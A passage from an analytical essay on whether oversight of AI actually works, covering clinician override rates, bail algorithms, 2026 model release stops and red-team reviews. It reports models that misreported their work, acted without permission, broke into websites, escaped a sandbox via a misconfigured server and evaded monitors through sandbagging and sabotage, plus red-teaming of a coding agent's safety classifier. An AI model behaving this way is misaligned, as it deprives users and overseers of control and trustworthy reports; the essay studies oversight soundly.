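However, overrides rose sharply. The paper doesn't report an override rate, but its accuracy figures limit what the rate could have been. In the first block, participants were wrong about 1.85 of the ten recordings on average, and the AI was wrong about one. Even if every participant caught the AI's mistake, they overrode at most 2.85 recommendations out of ten, or 29%. In the last block they overrode 58%. A hospital that tracked this rate across its doctors could have spotted the malfunction, even though most of the doctors had not. But patients would have been receiving more wrong diagnoses than before,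 so the increase would not have been a sign of better oversight.

In the first block, participants made the opposite error by rejecting correct advice. They averaged 1.85 wrong answers on ten recordings, and following the AI's one mistake can explain at most one of these. The remaining 0.85 or more must come from rejecting correct advice on the other nine recordings, a rate of nearly one in ten. Participants scored 81%, but would have scored 90% if they had always agreed with the AI.

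Making people form their own view before they see the AI's answer is a popular remedy for automation bias. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that they can reduce overreliance on AI. They did not help in this trial, where participants who had to answer first overrode 52% of the wrong advice in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, so the trial doesn't show that answering first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for similar tasks. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions an earlier trial in which cognitive forcing also failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

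Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in the initial answers dropped earlier than trust in the system did, even though those answers were no less accurate. Doubting themselves first was reasonable for a single recording. Suppose a doctor is right about three sounds in four and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds are eight to one that the AI is right whenever the two disagree. Thinking harder about one recording won't change those odds much. To find a reason to doubt the AI, she would have needed to notice that she disagreed with it far more often than she would with a 96% accurate system, and nobody had asked her to count the disagreements.

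The participants worked in a quiet room and had only a recording and a few facts about the patient. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, which should make errors easier to catch, but she may also be tired and rushed. Real malfunctions may also be subtler than those of an AI that is wrong every time.

### Checking harder outside medicine

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people judging a language model's answers to questions outside their expertise. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, with 192 people and a model that was 75% accurate, half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Either the gain was too small to affect the overall result, or the arguments also led some people away from correct answers.

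In their other experiment, participants researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who expects the model to be right can spend the review finding reasons to agree. To an auditor, the logs would have looked like careful review, because participants took their time and consulted other sources before approving.

### When more overrides make decisions worse

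Although people miss many errors, overriding more often helps only if they override the right cases. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, as in the first block of the heart-sound trial. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who frequently dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions.

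Some of the clearest evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings, which Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). In the courts they examined, an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge can override it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked. Ordering all judges to override more often would therefore probably add more bad decisions than good ones, while forbidding overrides would stop the best judges from improving on the algorithm.

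In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, sometimes in ways that bring back the biases the algorithm was supposed to remove. Green argues that the policies also do harm by letting agencies adopt faulty algorithms on the promise that someone will catch the mistakes. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence its form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

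Green's demand for evidence is sound, and the Polish system would not have met it. But people can sometimes do what he claims they can't. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse and decide whether to investigate. An algorithm gave each case a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made it show wrong scores, and the researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

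Like the participants in the heart-sound trial, these workers did not know their tool was faulty. One difference is probably that the workers had more information of their own. They had heard the caller's account, which was not part of the score, and they could look at the family's records. The trial participants had little beyond the recording that the AI also had. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the general point that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases. A person with her own source of information is much more likely to meet this condition.

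### Two override rates instead of one

This suggests splitting the override rate into how often people override the AI when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right. These are again the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, and p is now the share of the AI's answers that are wrong.

When there are only two possible answers, such as normal and abnormal, each override of a wrong answer corrects a mistake and each override of a right answer creates one. The reviewer therefore improves on the AI only if

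p·h > (1 − p)·f

For a reviewer's overrides to improve accuracy, more than half of them have to be right. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones makes 120 correct overrides and 80 incorrect ones. If the AI is wrong in only 100 cases, the same override rates produce 60 correct overrides and 90 incorrect ones, so her review lowers accuracy.

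| AI's error rate | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Override rate | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 12.5% | 95% | 88.5% |

If her hospital replaces the worse AI with the better one, she goes from helping patients to harming them without changing her habits. Her override rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, so her manager may well conclude that she has become complacent and tell her to override more.

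The comparison counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally bad. With the better AI, the reviewer creates just over three mistakes for each one she corrects. Her review may still be worthwhile if she catches missed heart defects and her own mistakes only lead to unnecessary follow-up appointments.

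## What do blocked, delayed and restricted model releases show?

Researchers can separate good overrides from bad ones among doctors and clerks because they make so many decisions. The companies that develop the most capable AI models make only a few major release decisions a year, and when a company holds a model back, nobody finds out what the model would have done if released. An outsider who wants to know whether the refusal reflects real oversight therefore has to look at how the decision was made.

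### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, several bodies share release decisions. The latest published version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

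OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The advisory group has no veto, because leadership can overrule it. Suppose the group advised against ten releases and leadership blocked eight of them. Outsiders would see eight blocked releases and might conclude that the group was powerful. The two releases that went ahead against its advice would look like ordinary launches.

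The board committee has more formal power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Such a delay is a veto if management can't end it. But the accounts of OpenAI's 2026 decisions attribute them to the company and don't credit the committee with forcing any.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds a rule that sounds firmer. Under this rule, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a decision OpenAI describes as partly "a holistic judgment". The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on deployment.

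To judge how strongly a refusal suggests real oversight, it helps to know how much the company gave up by not releasing the model, because a ceremonial reviewer has little reason to stop something valuable. It also helps to know whether a reviewer forced the decision or management made it freely, whether the company would have held the model back for other reasons, and whether the refusal lasted.

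### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the launch over concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

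Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization: it went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

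Both faults would have weakened users' own oversight of the agent. Users can refuse an action only if the agent asks first, and can undo a mistake only if they hear about it. Their rejection rate might even have fallen, because the agent would have stopped asking them about some of its riskier actions.

OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It did this on the eve of its annual developer conference, where it usually announces new products. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it lost an upgrade but still had new models to sell. OpenAI had already spent the money to train GPT-6.1 Astra, so that money doesn't count as a cost of refusing to release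 it.

Releasing the model could also have hurt OpenAI. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into an Australian health statistics site, American government websites and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI would have had a hard time defending itself if a model it knew to be more deceptive had caused the next incident. A purely self-interested company might therefore have cancelled the launch too, so the decision is weaker evidence of independent oversight than its cost first suggests.

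It is unclear from the reports who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns, the launch did not happen, and the head of safety systems explained the outcome. That is good evidence that testing changed what OpenAI did, which is the hardest to demonstrate of the three conditions for real oversight. But the researchers may have persuaded leaders who were already worried. Nobody outside the company knows whether the concerns would have stopped a launch that the leaders wanted.

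OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to keep working on the model, because a coding agent that misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Jain said OpenAI had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. OpenAI would have to solve that problem to satisfy customers even without safety concerns.

Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay. OpenAI told Zeff that it would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The September decision was a delay of about two months at most if that model is a repaired GPT-6.1, but a permanent block if it is a different model. A count of blocked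 releases would therefore be zero or one depending on how OpenAI builds and names its models.

The later model seems to behave better. The security company Gray Swan found in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of test runs, a lower rate than any other model it tracked. This fits with OpenAI having used the extra time to fix the problem, but doesn't prove it, because cheating on a task is different from lying about it afterwards, and the public can't run the same tests on a model that OpenAI never released.

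### Models released with restrictions

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that did better in those tests. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

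Here OpenAI was following a rule it had written earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had committed in its *Preparedness Framework* to pausing development at the Critical threshold to work on safeguards. Such a rule is better evidence than a decision made on the day, because OpenAI adopted it before it knew which model would be affected or how much money would be at stake. OpenAI also acted on a mere possibility. It says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, which makes it harder for a team to avoid the rule by running weak tests that find nothing.

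The rule's main weakness is that OpenAI wrote it, runs the tests and can change it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the *Preparedness Framework*, meant to cover more of the training process. The revision could make the rules stricter, but nobody outside OpenAI has to approve it.

OpenAI never refused to release GPT-6 Astra. Three days after it announced the slowdown, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still planned to release the model eventually. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. We don't know the original launch date, so we can't say how much of that time the safety work added.

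Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a conditioned release with two restrictions. Selected organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". A company might stagger a launch this way just to keep its servers from being overwhelmed. OpenAI also kept the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, which is stronger evidence of oversight because it withheld something that other customers might have paid for.

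OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors customers' use of GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools, at a "significant compute cost". It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

The same document describes a fault that OpenAI accepted. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

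OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was worse than its predecessor in one respect, but did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse in two. The company had an argument for treating them differently, since GPT-6 Astra evaded monitoring mostly when told to and was better behaved overall, while GPT-6.1 Astra misled users in tests of how well it followed their wishes. That distinction is reasonable, but it means OpenAI was weighing faults against improvements rather than applying a fixed minimum. An outsider who knew both sets of results in advance could not have been certain which model would pass.

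Several months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This counts as a refusal if the decision was about a launch to the general public, but as an approval with restrictions if it was about the model itself.

The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, but it also brought publicity, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising how powerful it is. Anthropic's stated reason still had substance. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

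Mythos Preview was still restricted when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had followed a similar path in 2019. Kobie recalls that it declined to release an early GPT model because it considered the model too dangerous. OpenAI released the full version nine months later.

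Companies also delay launches for reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the US and UK in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had complained that it lacked information about the product. Counting all late launches as safety decisions would therefore wrongly include a dispute over data protection.

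### Pauses in training

Developers can also stop work on a model long before release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring an activity increased the computing power needed for it by about 20%.

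This was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days before the pause that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company loses more by pausing alone at such a time than by pausing with its rivals. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and investors might have been more alarmed if the company had changed nothing.

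A second pause followed in September. According to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), a research model in training exploited a misconfigured server to get limited internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled during those 11 days, so the pause may already have put its October launch in doubt.

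Both pauses were more like a user interrupting an agent when something goes wrong than like someone refusing a permission prompt or surveillance request, because nobody had submitted anything for approval. An interruption can be valuable, but it may also mean that an earlier check failed.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways while staff were using it. The company's tests before deployment had not caught these failures, so it suspended access and designed new tests. This would add one to a count of stopped models, but the stop was needed because OpenAI had approved a model it should have questioned. The same is true of another unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated it only after the damage was done.

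In August, OpenAI also announced new monitoring rules that send the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Inattention should therefore lead to a pause, which is safer than at most review gates, where an inattentive reviewer lets things through. But the rule would make a count of pauses hard to interpret, because the teams would pause harmless activity whenever an alert took too long to investigate.

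On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

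The delay is better evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than a pause after a break-in would be, because no scandal forced Amodei to act. But he made the decision himself as chief executive, so it is no evidence of whether anyone at Anthropic could make him stop.

The six-week delay may also have changed little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

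Even if the estimate is right, the delay could still be useful. Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment work, and six weeks of that could prevent an accident even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. But the estimate does show that the length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect, since a company could sacrifice a great deal and achieve little, or fix a serious fault in an afternoon.

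### When the government refuses

In all of these cases, the company's management made the decision or went along with it. In June 2026, however, the US government overruled a company's management. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require a licence. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

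The department's action meets the definition of a veto because Anthropic could not set it aside. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Such a request is formally voluntary, but hard to refuse from a government that can force a product off the market.

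These interventions prove that the government can stop a release, but they are much weaker evidence that it stops the right ones. Anthropic bore most of the cost of the withdrawal, so the department had less reason to be sure of its case than a company has when it cancels its own product. The 19 days are also hard to interpret, because officials may have found a danger that Anthropic then fixed, or may have decided that there was no danger.

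The administration could clear this up by explaining what it tested and what it found, but as of early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some details of a hacking test are worth keeping secret because they could help attackers, but the number of models tested would be of little use to them.

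### Two readings of the same year

The table lists the main stops of 2026 by who made the decision and how long the stop lasted.

| Stop | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| No public release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About two months, until a similar model went on general release |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| Slowdown of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its own rule | 27 days from announcement to launch |
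| Pause in reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| Pause in training and testing the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No release, but a successor within ten weeks |
| Delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run | Anthropic's chief executive | At least six weeks |

A sceptic could read these stops as management choosing when to launch and describing that choice as oversight. The stops were short, and none of the companies in the table gave up a capability for good. A company that can end its own pause can do so as soon as the pause becomes expensive. OpenAI's stops also came during months of bad publicity, when looking cautious was in its interest.

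A defender can reply that a good release gate should not block products permanently. If reviewers send models back for changes, as the surveillance court does with applications, the result will be a series of short delays. Companies with no safety concerns would also have had little reason to stop training while a competitor continued.

We can decide between these readings by looking at what changed during a stop, but not by how long it lasted. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale with monitoring that the company pays for and with the model's strongest hacking capabilities held back. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards against the misuse that had kept Mythos Preview from the public. In both cases the delay changed what the public got, which favours the defender. The published facts don't show what changed, if anything, for the two models that the Commerce Department had Anthropic withdraw.

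The sceptic has the better case on who holds the power. The table contains no example of an internal reviewer stopping a release that management wanted. Such cases may have gone unreported, because a company has little reason to announce that its safety staff overruled its chief executive. But the known cases are evidence only that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic will sometimes give up weeks of sales or training when convinced of a danger. A new chief executive, or a current one under more pressure from investors, might be harder to convince.

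### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate a rejection rate from these cases, because no AI developer or government appears to publish how many models it reviewed, how many it refused and how many it approved with conditions.

OpenAI's rate of blocked releases in September 2026 depends on what counts as a decision. It released three GPT-6 models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it blocked one release in four. If two of the released models, Sol and Luna, were a single decision, the rate was one in three. Developers also train and test many versions of a model before one gets a launch date. If each version that staff tested and dropped counted as a refusal, the rate could be well above 50%, and most of the refusals would have nothing to do with safety.

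Developers mostly publish information about models that passed review. OpenAI's governance framework provides for a report on each model it covers, and the company publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches. A model that never launches may leave no public document, so an outsider could read every such report and find no record of a refusal.

News reports fill part of the gap, but they tend to cover dramatic cases. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch and confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it. If a team abandons a model six months earlier than that because it expects the safety tests to go badly, there may be nothing to report.

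OpenAI may soon create a better record. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working out the details. If it adopts the rule, each run will need its own file, and someone could count the files and how many led to a stop.

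The US already publishes how many cases the surveillance court and the Committee on Foreign Investment review, so secrecy need not rule out a similar count for AI models. For the government's AI review, we know only of two models withdrawn and one released with limits. Those three interventions would cover most of the models examined that year if officials examined four, but only 5% if they examined 60.

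## Do red-team objections show that dissent has any effect?

OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during testing, and the company cancelled the launch. Few objections have such a visible result. Most concern a single fault, and the people responsible for the product decide how to handle it without telling anyone outside the company.

Suppose a company announces that its red team raised 200 objections last year. The count would have been higher with more testers, more time or worse products. Testers can also increase it by reporting trivial faults, as can anyone assigned to argue against every proposal. If the count falls to 100 the following year, the products may have improved, or people may have learned that objecting was bad for their careers.

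To find out whether dissent has any effect, we have to follow objections individually and see what changed.

### From report to retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks in 2026 attacking the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the problems only in general terms. One is that a classifier has to distinguish safe destinations for information from unsafe ones.

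A coding agent often uploads code to a repository, a shared store for a project's files. The upload is routine if only the developer's team can read the repository, but it's a leak if anyone can. A classifier without access to that information can't reliably distinguish the two cases. A tester who finds this fault reports it with enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.

Somebody then rates how serious the fault is. On the scale Anthropic uses to grade harm in real sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A rating may also depend on how likely the harm is, and the people who would have to repair the fault have a reason to call the harm unlikely. But this fault is plausible. Inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked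 the attempt.

The next step is to check what was done about the objection. Anthropic fixed this fault by having its classifier check whether a repository is public, private or trusted before code goes there. It could instead have accepted the risk, since Apollo warns that giving a classifier more information makes it slower and more expensive, and gives attackers more places to hide malicious instructions. It could have rejected the objection, arguing that users are responsible for where they send their code. Or it could have left the objection open, which exposes users to the same danger as accepting the risk but doesn't require anyone to take responsibility for the decision.

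An entry marked "fixed" shows only that someone thinks the fault is gone. Retesting with new attacks of the same kind is a better check than repeating the original attack, because a developer can block that one attack without fixing the fault.

### What changed after Apollo's attacks

Apollo inserted simulated harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. These actions covered general failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and withheld another set. Anthropic fixed the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again.

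Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate, the share of attacks it failed to stop, fell from 12% to 7% across attacks the company had seen and attacks it had not. For the unseen attacks alone, the company reports that the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Suppose there were 1,000 unseen attacks and the classifier originally missed 12% of them. The retest would then have looked like this:

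| | Caught in the retest | Missed in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed at first (120)** | 60 | 60 |
| **Caught at first (880)** | about 862 | about 18 |

The classifier would now miss about 78 of the 1,000. Anthropic doesn't give the original miss rate for the unseen attacks, so the true result may differ.

Retesting the attacks that the classifier caught the first time helps distinguish repair from chance. If its decisions are partly random, some attacks that got through once will fail the next time even without a repair, and a company that retested only the successful attacks could mistake this for progress. But chance would also let through some attacks that the classifier had stopped, and without any repair the two changes should roughly cancel out. In the table, the classifier caught 60 attacks that it had previously missed and missed 18 that it had previously caught. Given the shares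 Anthropic reports, the miss rate on unseen attacks must have fallen if it started above about 4%.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the repaired classifier blocked, so the classifier may simply be blocking more actions of every kind. The company's description of the repairs suggests that the classifier did get better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but we would need the false-alarm rates from before and after the repairs to confirm this. The 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in everyday use, because Apollo designed its attacks to get through, and so it isn't comparable with the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers.

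This is still much better evidence than a count of objections, because it shows that the classifier behaved differently afterwards. But Anthropic had agreed to the attacks and wanted to make the classifier its default reviewer, so it had good reason to act on what Apollo found. The case doesn't show what happens to an objection when fixing the fault would delay a launch. Apollo also stood to gain from a success, since it now offers similar tests to other developers.

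### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Apollo could calculate a miss rate because it knew how many attacks it had inserted. A red team searching a system for unknown faults can't do this, because it doesn't know how many faults it failed to find.

A second team that searches separately can supply an estimate. Suppose it finds 15 faults, and ten of them are among the first team's 20. The first team therefore found ten of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the faults, its 20 imply a total of 30. With n₁ and n₂ for the numbers the teams found and m for the number they share, the estimate is

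N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unseen. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

The estimate also puts the first team's hit rate at 67% and the second's at 50%. Estimating reviewers' accuracy usually takes three people reviewing the same submissions, because their refusals can be mistakes. Two teams are enough here if someone confirms that every reported fault is real.

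Software engineers have used the method for decades. Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating software fault content before coding*, applied it to reviews of software designs. For the coffee-ordering agent's conversations, the method gives an estimate of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. The two people who checked them found 16 between them, which suggests they overlooked about one.

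These estimates assume that the teams work independently and that the faults one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some faults are easy for both teams to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the teams in the first example had shared 13 faults instead of 10, the estimated total would be 23, with only about one unseen.

Faults that neither team can find distort the estimate even more. Suppose the system has another 30 faults that only an expert in its hardware would notice, and neither team includes such an expert. The teams' lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 60. Two teams with the same training and tools could easily miss the same faults and produce a reassuringly low estimate.

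The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the teams divide the system between them and so find few of the same faults, or if they describe the same fault so differently that nobody notices the match.

Even when the assumptions hold, small numbers leave a wide margin of error. In the example with ten shared faults, the standard error is about three, so there could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 11 unseen faults. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested such estimates on real inspections and found that they could be far too low when there were few inspectors. For a developer with two red teams, the result is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess, unless the teams deliberately looked in different places.

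### When one review both agrees and objects

An objection can also concern the argument that a system is safe. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it presents its argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews these reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of the company's claim that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

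METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A count of verdicts would include the approval but omit at least one objection that a count of criticisms would include. The objection may matter more in the long run, because Anthropic's next models will be more capable, which weakens METR's main reason for agreeing, and the faults in the company's methods will remain unless it fixes them.

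METR gave another mixed verdict in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI systems speeding up research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The effect of such objections is harder to establish than in the Apollo case. During a pilot review in 2025, METR and Anthropic each revised their documents several times in response to their exchanges, so some objections probably had an effect before anyone outside could count them. In 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic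 Risk Report* (2026) to account for them. The update's summary still described the support as inadequate, so Anthropic might have recorded the objection as fixed when METR still considered it open.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic's models had become more capable, which could explain the change by itself. A company could settle such questions by recording which objection, if any, led to each revision.

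Outsiders sometimes can't judge whether an objection was right. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

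Anthropic also had the right to block publication of the October review of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions. But a company with that right can keep the harshest reviews private, and the published ones would then make its critics look milder than they are.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Dario Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have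 to step aside.

Gyges is right that METR lacked authority, because none of these reviews gave it the power to stop a release. But METR publicly called Anthropic's report inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that it lacks independence. That evidence is only moderate, because METR agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company. Outside objections can also precede clear changes in practice. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR described gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

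### When objecting becomes costly

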